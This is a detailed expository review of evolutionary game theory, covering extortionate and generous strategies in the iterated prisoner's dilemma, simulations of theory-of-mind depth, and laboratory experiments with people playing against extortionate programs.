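In a large population, mutants that cooperate with one another outscore the residents once their share exceeds 1/(1 + g). Under weak selection, as described earlier, selection favours a mutant if this threshold is below one third, which happens when the residents are so generous that g is above 2.

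Stewart and Plotkin's exact condition for a population of N is that g must be no greater than (2N − 1)/(N + 1):

| Population size | Largest value of g that resists every mutant |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (no generous strategy qualifies) |
| 3 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 1.97 |

Some generous strategies are therefore safe in populations of three or more, meaning that selection favours no mutant over them, even one with a longer memory. Unconditional cooperators can still replace them by drift, as in the cycle described above.

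In populations of three or more, generous strategies can also replace extortioners and every other zero-determinant strategy that doesn't fully cooperate with its own kind. Stewart and Plotkin started 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players with extortion, and on average these evolved to generosity. When they allowed all memory-one strategies, populations spent over 100 times as long near the safe generous strategies as they would have by chance. These strategies make up a very small part of the whole range, so the populations weren't necessarily generous most of the time. In the smallest populations, extortion was common and generosity almost absent.

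Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund concluded that selection disfavours zero-determinant strategies in populations of any reasonable size. This is still true of the class as a whole, which includes extortioners and equalizers, as Stewart and Plotkin also found. The two papers differ more on win-stay lose-shift. Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that selection favours over it, although their simulated populations still spent much of their time near win-stay lose-shift.

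### Whether successful strategies extort

Some strategies that are not generous also do well. Knight and colleagues, in whose tournament of 204 strategies extortioners finished near the bottom, measured how closely each strategy's play resembled extortion. For each match, they estimated how often a player cooperated after each of the four outcomes and calculated the distance from those rates to the nearest extortionate strategy. They found that the top scorers extorted only some weak opponents, whereas the factor-2 extortioner came close to extorting almost everyone.

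Knight and colleagues then used the tournament scores in the replicator equation, starting with equal shares and leaving out strategies that know the length of the game. Only 39 strategies ended with more than 1 per cent of the population, and the two tournament leaders had the largest shares. So strategies that extort selectively can survive selection. These strategies respond to how the opponent plays, and so achieve what Adami and Hintze's tag was meant to do. In the 2019 version of the paper, Knight and colleagues argued that no memory-one strategy can be this selective.

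These results have two weaknesses. The success of the top strategies is not an independent test, because researchers had trained them to score well in tournaments of this kind. Play that resembles extortion also isn't always profitable. Against the lowest-scoring opponents, many of them defectors and extortioners, the top strategies often ended up in mutual defection, which looks more like self-defence than exploitation.

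### Players who have neighbours or learn

Most of these simulations match players at random, and each player keeps the same rule until it dies or copies another player's. The simulations show which rules spread under those conditions, but not what a player would do if it could work out the effect of its own rule.

How players update their strategies matters more than whether they are matched at random. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) puts five strategies on networks, where players meet only their neighbours. When players copied successful neighbours, extortion disappeared whatever the payoffs. With myopic updating, in which a player considers what another strategy would earn against its current neighbours, all five strategies could coexist if the temptation to defect was large enough or some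 players had many more neighbours than others.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, replaced copying with individual learning. Each of their 2,500 players had two probabilities, p for cooperating after the opponent cooperated and q for cooperating after it defected. At each step, every player adjusted p and q in the direction that most increased its own average payoff against the whole population. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raised the other player's by 1. An extra act of cooperation therefore increases a player's payoff only if it raises the opponent's probability of cooperating in the next round by more than 1/2, which means the opponent's p − q must exceed 1/2.

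When all players learned at the same rate, the population ended up always defecting. When their learning rates varied widely, it ended up close to generous tit-for-tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and here forgives about half of all defections.

In both cases q first fell to almost zero. The p of fast learners also fell considerably, while some slow learners kept a high p and later made cooperation profitable for the others. By Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's formula, a player with q = 0 and p between 1/2 and 1 is an extortioner in this game. The slow learners who restore cooperation are thus close to extortioners, so extortion is again a step toward cooperation. But unlike the slow hosts, they don't keep most of the gains, because everyone belongs to one population and ends up with nearly the same strategy.

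Wolfe and Plotkin also disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat, 500 times with equal learning rates and 500 times with varied ones. Cooperation always recovered with varied rates but never with equal ones. Small random errors in learning also led a population with equal rates to cooperate, but two such learners on their own still ended up defecting.

Selection can also act on how players learn. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) models players who switch between cooperation and defection during their lives, and whose sensitivity to payoff differences evolves over generations. In most prisoner's dilemmas, sensitivity keeps rising and average payoffs fall, because more sensitive players learn faster that defection gives a higher payoff.

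In some snowdrift games, where each player wants the other to be the one who cooperates, the less sensitive player earns more. It sometimes defects even when this lowers its payoff, and its more sensitive opponent responds by cooperating. Couto and colleagues compare this to the Red King effect. Most of their results concern players who choose a single move at a time. In a brief extension where players choose between always-defect and tit-for-tat, sensitivity rises without limit or settles at a finite level, depending on how much the players value later rounds.

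## Population simulations: whether selection favours reasoning about others

None of the players in those simulations tried to work out what an opponent was thinking. In other simulations, players who reason about their opponents compete with players who don't, so selection can act on reasoning. If deeper reasoning always brought a higher payoff, each generation would reason more deeply than the last. People in experiments usually reason only a step or two ahead, so much of this work is about what could stop that increase.

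### Levels of reasoning

Researchers usually measure depth of reasoning with the level-k model. A level-0 player doesn't reason and, in the simplest version, picks a move at random. A level-1 player assumes its opponent is level 0 and makes the best reply, a level-2 player does the same for a level-1 opponent, and so on.

In a single round of one snowdrift game, mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns nothing, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 1. A level-1 player expects the opponent to cooperate or defect with equal probability, which makes defecting worth 2.5 and cooperating worth 2, so the player defects. A level-2 player expects defection and cooperates. A level-3 player expects cooperation and defects, as a level-1 player does. Under the replicator dynamics, the population settles where two thirds defect and both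 moves earn 5/3 on average.

Levels 1 and 2 can therefore coexist even if reasoning carries no penalty. Level 3 gets the same payoff as level 1, because payoffs depend on moves and not on the reasons for them. Even a level-0 player who tosses a coin does as well. Stahl reached a similar conclusion in an early model, which *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) summarises as showing that being right is as good as being smart. If each level of reasoning carried even a small penalty, level 3 would lose to level 1 and disappear.

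Mohlin (2012), in *Evolution of theories of mind*, found that lower levels of reasoning coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions. Mohlin also extended the model to learning by replacing the coin toss with the average of past play. Level 1 then follows fictitious play, and level 2 best-responds to a fictitious player.

### Learners who model learners

A player in a repeated game can also watch how its opponent learns. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, designed players for this case called k-ToM, short for theory of mind of depth k. Depth is the number of layers of "I think that you think" a player can handle, a measure of sophistication that comes from Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*.

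A 0-ToM player estimates how likely the opponent is to choose each move and revises the estimate after every round. If it assumes that these probabilities never change, it behaves much like fictitious play. A 1-ToM player assumes that it faces a 0-ToM player. From the opponent's moves, it infers how fast the opponent revises its estimates and how randomly it chooses, and then works out what the opponent now expects. A 2-ToM player allows for either a 0-ToM or a 1-ToM opponent, so it must also learn which one it faces. A k-ToM player considers all the levels below its own and no others.

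In matching pennies, which Devaine and colleagues call hide and seek, a 0-ToM matcher who has mostly seen heads will lean towards heads. A 1-ToM mismatcher knows its own past moves, so it can predict this lean and play tails. As the tails accumulate, the matcher starts to expect tails, and the mismatcher switches back to heads. In the simulations, 0-ToM players were almost always wrong about what a 1-ToM opponent would do next.

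Devaine and colleagues paired five depths, from 0 to 4, in all 25 combinations. Each pair played 512 rounds, and they repeated every pairing 500 times. The second game was battle of the sexes, in which both players gain by making the same choice but each prefers a different one. The two games gave very different results:

| Pair | Hide and seek | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Different depths | The deeper player wins | Both do well |
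| Both depth 0, or both depth 1 | Neither gains on average | They fail to coordinate |
| Same depth, 2 or more | Neither gains on average | Both do well |

In hide and seek, the deeper player's advantage shrank as the gap in depth grew. A 4-ToM player has to consider more kinds of opponent than a 1-ToM player, so it predicts a 0-ToM player less accurately. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost of sophistication. It arises from the difficulty of the inference, without any added penalty for brain tissue or time.

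In battle of the sexes, the shallower player predicted its partner well and was at no disadvantage. 1-ToM players with deeper partners earned the highest payoffs. Two 2-ToM players can't recognise each other, since neither considers it possible that its partner is also 2-ToM, but they coordinate anyway. One comes to believe that its partner is 0-ToM and the other that its partner is 1-ToM, so they act like players of different depths. In hide and seek, by contrast, each usually concludes that the other is one level below it.

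Devaine and colleagues then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. When the population played only hide and seek, 0-ToM players died out first, then 1-ToM, 2-ToM and 3-ToM, until only the deepest type remained. When it played only battle of the sexes, a mixture of 1-ToM and 2-ToM players survived. When it played both, the same mixture took over once battle of the sexes made up a large enough share of encounters, and longer games lowered the share needed. 0-ToM players survived only when pairs met for a single round.

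Level 4 was the deepest level simulated, so we can't tell from the simulations whether competition would stop at some greater depth. The shrinking advantage of deeper reasoning wouldn't stop it, because in a zero-sum game a type can take over with even a small gain over every other type. The evidence for the limit at depth 2 is stronger, since the limit appeared even though deeper types were available and carried no penalty. It also held when two types without theory of mind were added. Of these, players who always used the equilibrium mixture never lasted, and reinforcement learners lasted only in very short games.

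In the prisoner's dilemma, however, k-ToM players of every depth defect, as fictitious play does, because they use their forecast only to choose the best move for the current round. A 1-ToM player models how its opponent learns but doesn't choose moves to influence what the opponent will learn. Strategic teaching requires choosing moves for that purpose, so these simulations don't show whether selection would favour it.

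### Seeing the end of the game

A limited reasoner can also gain from its limits if others notice them. *Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) studied a prisoner's dilemma of random length in which players differ in how early they realise the game is about to end. A short-sighted player recognises only the last round, while a far-sighted one recognises each of the last three. Before play starts, each player learns with probability p how far ahead the other can see.

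Heller describes a population in which everyone plays win-stay lose-shift, and so cooperates, until they foresee the end of the game. Everyone defects in the last round, and far-sighted players also defect in the round before it. In the third-to-last round, a far-sighted player cooperates unless it has learned that its opponent is far-sighted too. Defecting then against a short-sighted opponent would be a mistake, because the opponent would retaliate in the next round, when the far-sighted player had planned to exploit it.

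With p at one half and payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, the last three rounds bring the following totals on average:

| Total over the last three rounds | Against short-sighted | Against far-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted earns | 9 | 5 |
| Far-sighted earns | 10 | 4.5 |

Short-sighted and far-sighted players each do better when they are rare, and they earn the same when a third of the population is short-sighted. Far-sighted players gain a point by exploiting short-sighted ones in the second-to-last round. But when two far-sighted players meet, at least one usually finds out that the other is far-sighted and defects a round earlier, so they lose more than a point.

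This calculation deducts nothing from players' payoffs for foresight. Heller proves that such a mixture is stable under that assumption, as long as p is neither too low nor too high. If p is close to 0, opponents seldom notice short-sightedness, so it brings no benefit. If p is close to 1, players who can see each other's foresight each try to defect before the other. Populations that behave differently can also be stable, including some that alternate between cooperation and defection. But when the payoff from mutual cooperation is more than three times that from mutual defection, this mixture is the only stable population that starts out cooperating.

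Short-sightedness sustains cooperation in Heller's model, as the suspicion that a player can only play tit-for-tat did in the model by Kreps and colleagues. In the earlier model, a player who really was limited to tit-for-tat earned less than one who only imitated it. Heller's short-sighted players, however, earn as much as the far-sighted ones, so selection does not act against them.

### Deceiving less sophisticated players

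Sophistication might also help a player hide its intentions. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) give each player a cognitive level and a set of preferences, which may differ from the payoffs that selection acts on. Higher cognitive levels reduce those payoffs more. When players of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the other player's preferences and can make that player believe anything about the deceiver's coming move. Otherwise, both players see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium of the game that those preferences define.

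The result depends on what Heller and Mohlin call the effective cost of deception. They divide each higher level's cost by its chance of deceiving a player at the lowest level, and take the smallest ratio. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is stable if this ratio is larger than the gain from defecting against a cooperator, which is 2 with the standard payoffs. A level that costs 0.5 and deceives one lowest-level player in five has a ratio of 2.5, so it doesn't threaten cooperation. If it deceives one in two, the ratio is 1 and cooperation breaks down.

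When cooperation is stable, everyone stays at the lowest level of sophistication, because higher levels bring no benefit. When the fitness penalty for deception is too small, no population is stable, and Heller and Mohlin conjecture that naive cooperators and a mixture of levels replace each other in an endless cycle. They also found that if undeceived players sometimes fail to see each other's preferences, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma isn't stable, however large the penalty.

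Different levels can coexist in rock-paper-scissors, where the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. In one of Heller and Mohlin's examples, level-2 players always deceive level-1 players but have 1 more deducted from their payoff, and the deduction for level 3 is too large to be worthwhile. If a tenth of the population is at level 1, those players lose to the nine tenths at level 2 and tie among themselves, for an average of −0.9. Level-2 players win 0.1 on average before the deduction of 1, so they also end up at −0.9. Everyone would get 0 if nobody were sophisticated. Level 1 survives here only because of the payoff penalty for sophistication, whereas in Heller's model the short-sighted players survive without one.

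### Games that keep changing

The populations described so far play the same one or two games throughout. Robalino and Robson argue that theory of mind is most useful when new games keep appearing. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2013), in *The Evolution of 'Theory of Mind'*, make this argument using a model in which players take turns until the game ends in some outcome. Players know how much they value each outcome, but not how much the others do. Each game draws its outcomes at random from a pool, which gains new outcomes over time.

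A naive player learns each game separately, by playing it again and again. A player with theory of mind learns what others want. Once it has seen players in some role choose outcome A over outcome B, it knows how they will choose between A and B in any other game. This leaves it with far less to learn. In a game with two stages and two moves at each, there are four possible endings:

| Outcomes in the pool | Possible games | Pairs of outcomes to compare |
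|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160,000 | 190 |
| 100 | 100,000,000 | 4,950 |

Kimbrough and colleagues prove that if the pool grows at an intermediate rate, the chance that a theory-of-mind player knows the relevant preferences approaches one, while the chance that a naive player has met the current game before approaches zero. Although they generously assume that naive players play perfectly the second time they see a game, selection in the long run leaves only theory-of-mind players who use what they know to reason backwards from the end.

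Kimbrough and colleagues illustrate the difference with vervet monkeys. A monkey on the losing side of a fight sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and both sides scatter. The monkey may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may have given the call by accident in an earlier fight, found that it worked and repeated it since. Only a monkey that understands the fear could work out how to use it in a new situation.

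The argument supports a modest kind of theory of mind, in which players need to know what others want but not what others believe about them. They also meet new opponents each time, so they have no reason to sacrifice anything now to change how an opponent behaves later. Qi and Vul, whose simulations Lenaerts and colleagues summarise, likewise found that uncertainty about the game helps a player who infers others' attitudes. This advantage largely disappears in a long game between the same two players with fixed payoffs, because a naive learner has time to catch up.

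### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, combined inference about others with a willingness to help them. Their player, the Bayesian Reciprocator, chooses the move that maximises

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ Rⱼ

Here Rᵢ is player i's own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player j, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability i assigns to j also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. Player i values j's payoff as much as its own if it is certain that j is one, and ignores j's payoff if it is certain that j isn't. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore call it a "parochial cooperator".

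After each move, the player updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new belief in type U ∝ P(move | U, the game, what j believes about i) × old belief in type U

The initial probability that the other player is a Reciprocator is one half, and the other types share the rest equally. The dependence on what j believes about i could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by having players assume that everyone who saw the same events draws the same conclusions.

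In the simplest case, a player can keep what it has or pay 1 to give another player 3. Each player may be a Reciprocator, a selfish player, who never gives, or an altruist, who always does. A Reciprocator gives when 3B is greater than 1, where B is the probability it assigns to its partner being a Reciprocator. B starts at one half, so the Reciprocator starts by giving. If the partner gives too, B rises to about two thirds. If the partner keeps, B drops below 5 per cent at an error rate of 2.5 per cent, and the Reciprocator stops giving.

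How a Reciprocator interprets the same refusal depends on what happened before it. If the Reciprocator itself kept first, perhaps by accident, a partner of its own type would be right to keep in return. The refusal then fits both a selfish partner and a fellow Reciprocator, so it does much less damage to the relationship. Once a Reciprocator is almost certain of its partner, it tends to attribute a single refusal to error.

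Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first tested the three types in populations of ten. The costs, benefits and number of options changed with every decision, so a rule such as tit-for-tat could not have worked by copying a partner's last move. Selfish players were the most common type when each pair played one or two rounds, and Reciprocators were the most common when they played three or more. In games of nine rounds, Reciprocators remained more common than selfish players as long as errors affected less than about 30 per cent of moves.

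Reciprocators also did well when players never met twice but could watch each other's encounters. However, selfish players took over when observers misread 7.5 per cent of moves or more. Players keep track of each other's beliefs by assuming that they share the same evidence, and misread moves make that assumption false.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated populations of 100 playing the prisoner's dilemma and compared the Reciprocator with standard strategies, including tit-for-tat, a generous version of it, win-stay lose-shift and an extortioner with a factor of 2. Without Reciprocators, the most common strategy was win-stay lose-shift when games were long and errors rare, and always-defect otherwise. When Reciprocators were included, they were the most common in nearly every condition. The other cooperative strategies broke down once more than a tenth of moves were errors, while the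 Reciprocator still worked with two or three times as many. Always-defect still won when games were very short and cooperation brought little benefit.

### Is it theory of mind or concern for similar players?

The Reciprocator differs from a selfish player in two ways: it infers what type its partner is, and it cares about the payoffs of partners like itself. Inference alone would not have made it cooperate. Devaine and colleagues' players infer a great deal about their opponents but still defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because they value only their own payoff. Caring about others' payoffs is not enough either, since the altruists in these simulations care about everyone and lose to selfish players. The Reciprocator succeeds because it cares only about players who will care about its payoff in return.

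This doesn't show how much theory of mind the restriction requires. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a player must consider its partner's beliefs to tell justified retaliation from selfishness. That is plausible, but the main comparisons don't include a Reciprocator that lacks only this ability. Such a player could, for example, have the same conditional concern but judge partners by how often they have helped. The closest alternative they tested was a player that tries to keep its total payoff equal to its partner's, and the Reciprocator beat it.

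Memory may explain part of the Reciprocator's advantage in the prisoner's dilemma. The standard strategies respond only to the last round or ignore history, while the Reciprocator uses everything it has seen. A long record makes it much easier to tell an accident from a habit, with or without a theory of mind. A fairer opponent would be a rule that also tracks the whole game but doesn't model its partner's beliefs.

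The Reciprocator also starts with a list of every type in the tournament, so its beliefs contain the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires and that Nachbar found hard to obtain. Changing the initial weight on its own type made little difference, but leaving a rival off the list would be a harder test. One such rival could act exactly like a Reciprocator until the last round and then keep everything. If each pair plays a fixed number of rounds, this mimic would earn more against Reciprocators than they earn from one another, just as a last-round defector does against tit-for-tat.

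Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that a Reciprocator's behaviour is itself the signal, unlike the tag in Adami and Hintze's calculation, so a cheat has to cooperate to send it. Faking is still possible, but in a long game it means giving up a lot of payoff. Their selfish players don't try it because they consider only the current decision, whereas the players in the model by Kreps and colleagues look ahead. The simulations therefore show that conditional concern beats short-sighted selfishness, but they don't test it against selfish players who plan ahead, who would be the hardest to beat.

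### Optimistic reasoning in the centipede game

The players in two further studies have fixed beliefs about others. Both studies use the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which doubles the pot, or taking 80 per cent of it, which ends the game. The pot starts at 0.5. Backward induction implies that the first player should take at once and get 0.4, but people usually let the pot grow for a while.

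Lenaerts and colleagues gave each player a starting belief about when others will take and a number of reasoning steps, k. A player who believes others will take at step 3 and reasons one step takes at step 2. A player with the same belief who reasons two steps expects its opponent to take at step 2, so it takes at step 1. Each step of reasoning can go wrong, with a probability of about 19 per cent in the version that best fits experiments with people.

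In a four-step game with 500 players, the most common depth was k = 2, and players with k above 3 were the rarest, even though reasoning carried no penalty. The surviving reasoners also started from the belief that others would take later than they really did. Under strong selection, the population settled on players who first assume that no one will ever take and then reason three steps back. These players take about halfway through the game, as people do.

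This outcome depends on how the players reason. In the version that produced it, players keep their previous conclusion unless taking one step earlier would pay more. Lenaerts and colleagues tried two other versions, and under strong selection both led to populations that take at the first step. The optimism also disappeared when the pot stayed the same size throughout, and players who don't reason then became the most common. The error rate and selection strength came from fitting the model to human play, so the resemblance to that play is weak evidence that evolution took this course.

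In *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) let different ways of reasoning compete. Some players made unbiased errors, some erred only towards taking earlier, and some only towards taking later. Two other types didn't reason about the opponent in this way. One took at the first opportunity, as backward induction prescribes, and the other aimed for its own largest possible payoff.

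In the six-step game with errors at about 19 per cent, optimists who reasoned one step took over completely once selection was strong enough. With errors at 6 per cent, optimists still made up more than 60 per cent of the population under strong selection, and the most common depth of reasoning rose to two steps. Players who took at the first opportunity almost disappeared in every case. At the weaker selection that best fits human play, the replicator equation led to a stable mixture of 60 per cent one-step optimists and 40 per cent players who don't reason.

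The payoffs near the end of the game explain this mixture. At step five, the first player can take 6.4. If it passes, it gets 3.2 when the second player takes at step six, but 25.6 when the second player mistakenly passes. Against optimists, who make this mistake 18.6 per cent of the time, passing yields about 7.4 on average. A player who never reasons always passes at step five and so gets this higher average. But such players never pass at step six, so the gain shrinks as they spread.

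The length of the game matters because each extra step doubles the payoff that a mistaken pass can bring. Optimists had no clear advantage in the four-step game. In the eight-step game, Saponara and colleagues found that optimists made up more than half of the population at any error rate between 5 and 20 per cent. At higher error rates, reasoning of any kind was a disadvantage, because each step of reasoning added more noise than useful information.

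Within each simulation, however, all the reasoners made errors equally often, and only the direction of the errors differed. In a population of one-step optimists with an error rate below 20 per cent, a player who reasoned one step and never erred would earn more than the optimists. Selection favoured optimism over other kinds of error, but the simulations included no accurate reasoners of the same depth.

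## Laboratory experiments with people

In a laboratory, a researcher can have a person play against a programmed opponent and infer from the person's choices how they reason, whereas in a simulation the researcher decides how every player reasons. Under Press and Dyson's theory, a person playing against an extortioner should learn to cooperate if they care only about their own score, but may refuse if they hope to change the extortioner's behaviour.

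### Facing an extortionate program

Hilbe and colleagues had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one of four programs. Each point in the standard payoff table was worth ten cents. The students didn't know that they faced a program or how long the game would last. According to McAvoy and colleagues' reanalysis of the data, they were told only that each was "matched with an opponent with whom they will interact for many rounds".

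Two of the programs were extortioners, which defected in the first round. The other two were generous zero-determinant strategies, which cooperated in the first round and whose shortfall from 3 points was a fixed multiple of the student's. The table lists what each program earned and its chance of cooperating after each outcome, with the program's move written first.

| Program | CC | CD | DC | DD | Points per round |
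|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner, factor 3 | 0.692 | 0 | 0.538 | 0 | 1.92 |
| Extortioner, factor 1.5 | 0.857 | 0 | 0.786 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Generous, factor 1.5 | 1 | 0.077 | 1 | 0.154 | 2.35 |
| Generous, factor 3 | 1 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.364 | 2.37 |

The factor-3 extortioner uses the largest possible φ, twice the value in Press and Dyson's example, so it gains control over the scores sooner. By the earlier bookkeeping argument, after 60 rounds the expected gap between its surplus and three times the student's is at most 13/60, about 0.2 points.

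The extortionate programs outscored their human partners and the generous programs scored lower than theirs, as the theory requires. But the generous programs earned 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 68 per cent of rounds with the generous programs and in only 34 per cent with the extortionate ones. With the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. With the extortionate programs it hardly rose, and a third of the students never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

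A student who cooperated ten percentage points less often with the factor-3 extortion program lost about 0.11 points a round, while the program lost 0.29. Hilbe and colleagues call this refusal to cooperate costly punishment and note that the ratio of the two losses, about 2.6, is typical of experiments in which people pay to fine each other. However, the linear relation between the scores implies a ratio near 3 whatever the student's motive. A questionnaire after the game gives better evidence for a fairness motive, since more than half of the participants said that equality had affected their decisions.

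A simple habit could also explain much of the result. Students cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after it had defected. Solving the Markov chain for each program shows that a player who followed exactly these two probabilities against every opponent would cooperate on average 37 per cent of the time with the extortioners and 63 per cent with the generous programs, close to the students' actual rates of 34 and 68 per cent. Such a player has no sense of fairness and no opinion about the opponent's behaviour. The two probabilities come from the same data, so the match isn't an independent test. Still, it means that the students could have withheld cooperation without noticing the extortion. Extortion is hard to notice, as Hilbe and colleagues point out, because no single move reveals it as a low offer does in the ultimatum game.

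### Why a longer game gave the opposite result

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that 60 rounds were too few and that people would respond differently to a machine. They had 256 students play the two factor-3 programs from the earlier experiment for at least 60 or at least 500 rounds. Half of the students knew they were playing a fixed computer program, and the others knew only that their opponent was fixed.

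| Experiment | Rounds | Students knew it was a program | Program that scored more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbe and colleagues | 60 | No | Generous |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | No | Generous |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| Wang and colleagues | 500 | No | Generous, by a wider margin |
| Wang and colleagues | 500 | Yes | Extortioner, by 2.94 to 2.26 |

The earlier result holds under its own conditions. The extortioner won only when the game lasted 500 rounds and people knew they were playing a program. Cooperation with the extortioner then rose from 56 per cent in the first hundred rounds to 76 per cent in the last hundred, whereas it fell over 500 rounds when the opponent was not identified.

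It isn't obvious why people need so many rounds, but the slow rise in cooperation looks more like learning from one's own score than from the extortioner's replies. The extortioner always answers defection with defection, and it answers cooperation with cooperation more than half the time. Someone who cooperates in 20 of the first 60 rounds and writes down the replies has enough evidence to see this, and the students had pen and paper for the purpose. Someone who watches only their own score needs many rounds to see that cooperating is better, because full cooperation earns just 0.9 points a round more than full defection, while single-round scores range from 0 to 5. Learning from scores in this way is close to what Press and Dyson assumed of their evolutionary player.

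The effect of knowing about the program has at least two possible explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. Another possibility, which Press and Dyson raised, is that refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might give way. A fixed program can't give way, but students who were told only that they had a "fixed opponent" may have thought this meant the same partner throughout. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would give in as readily to a human they knew would never change strategy.

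Although the extortioner outscored the generous program, it averaged slightly less over the whole game than the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation earns. Half of the extortioners did earn more than 3 points, and the average rose to 3.13 in the last 60 rounds. The generous program was a weak rival, since a person who always defects against it still earns 2.23 points a round and leaves the program with 0.69. Neither experiment included a fair program such as tit-for-tat. If such a program could get people to cooperate nearly all the time, it would earn about 3 points a round from the first rounds on, and the extortioner would need a very long game to catch up.

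### When people do the extorting

People have to find an extortion strategy themselves and stick to it while their partner retaliates, whereas a computer program can be set to extort throughout. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had 102 students play each other in pairs for 49 rounds. In one version, a randomly chosen member of each pair could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10 per cent more than the partner. In another, either member could win it, and in the third there was no such bonus.

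| | No bonus for winning | One player eligible | Both eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of cooperation | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Average earnings per round | €0.231 | €0.189 | €0.190 |

Where only one player was eligible for the bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible players got far enough ahead to collect it. Their partners often defected in protest, but the players whom Becks and Milinski classed as extortionate didn't become more accommodating in the last 19 rounds. These players earned much more than the generous players in the version without a bonus, though they would have earned less if the bonus were excluded. This is unsurprising, because the bonus was large compared with average earnings from all 49 rounds, which were only about €9.

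The bonus changes the players' goal. In the ordinary game a lead over the partner is worth nothing in itself, but here a lead of 10 per cent earned a bonus worth more than the game. The experiment shows that people will hold out against retaliation if someone pays them to win. It is weaker evidence that they discovered extortion in Press and Dyson's sense. Becks and Milinski selected their extortioners largely from players who had finished at least 10 per cent ahead, then tested whether those players gained more from the partner's cooperation than the partner did. Winners are likely to show this pattern whatever strategy they used, and Becks and Milinski themselves say that the behaviour wasn't strict extortion.

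Extortion also made partners less willing to play again. Players rated whether they would play again with the same partner on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players received an average of 2.0, while extortioners in the version with one eligible player received 5.1, although they rated their own partners 2.75. This resentment has no effect in a laboratory because nobody can leave. Becks and Milinski cite earlier work, including *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, that also found extortion where one player had enough power to prevent the other from resisting.

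D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, got people to extort without paying them to win. They used a trust game in which mutual cooperation pays 4. Player 1 decides whether to trust, and at the same time Player 2 decides whether to honour the trust. Player 1 does best to trust if Player 2 is likely to honour it more than a quarter of the time. Player 2 can therefore extort simply by honouring trust often enough to keep Player 1 trusting and breaking it the rest of the time.

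Whether this can last depends on what Player 1 can observe. If Player 1 sees only Player 2's last action, no equilibrium gives Player 2 more than 4. Player 2 may as well break trust every time if Player 1 forgives a breach, and loses more than it gains from an occasional breach if Player 1 punishes it. If Player 1 instead sees how often Player 2 has honoured trust, there is an equilibrium in which Player 2 gets more than 4. Player 1 tolerates a rate of 75 per cent and withdraws as soon as the rate falls below it, so Player 2 has a reason to stay at 75.

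The experiment, with 112 students in Trento, compared these two kinds of information. Students first chose round by round, then wrote down a strategy for a computer to play. Students had a new partner in each round.

| Share of Players 2 who | Saw-last-move condition | Saw-frequency condition |
|---|---|---|
| Earned more than 4, choosing by round | 0% | 34% |
| Earned more than 4, with a written strategy | 0% | 59% |
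| Always cooperated, choosing by round | 26% | 14% |
| Always cooperated, with a written strategy | 48% | 24% |

Many people in the condition where players saw the last move also tried to take more than their share, but this only reduced cooperation. When players could see frequencies, the most common written strategy was to honour trust 75 per cent of the time, and no Player 1 insisted on 100 per cent. Between 17 and 28 per cent of Player 1s, depending on the method, would accept a rate of only 25 per cent, which left them almost nothing from cooperating. In ultimatum games, by comparison, rarely more than a tenth of people accept the most unfavourable offers.

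D'Arcangelo and colleagues take this to mean that fairness matters less in their game. The rotation of partners probably contributed to the result. A Player 1 who rejects an unfair partner immediately earns less, and any improvement in that partner's behaviour mostly benefits other people. But a student who plays 60 rounds with the same opponent can hope to benefit personally from holding out. The two results are compatible because people accept an unequal split more readily when refusing can't get them a better one, just as they gave in more readily to a known program.

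### The price of a principle

These experiments involve small amounts of money. In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, a student who always cooperated with the factor-3 extortioner could expect about €11.40 from the 60 rounds, and one who always defected about €6. Refusing to cooperate for an hour therefore cost a student at most about €5.40, and students also received €10 for turning up. Someone who would pay that much to avoid being exploited might still give in if their salary depended on it. The extortioner would then have more to lose as well, but in this experiment it was a program, so nobody knows how long a person in its position would have held out.

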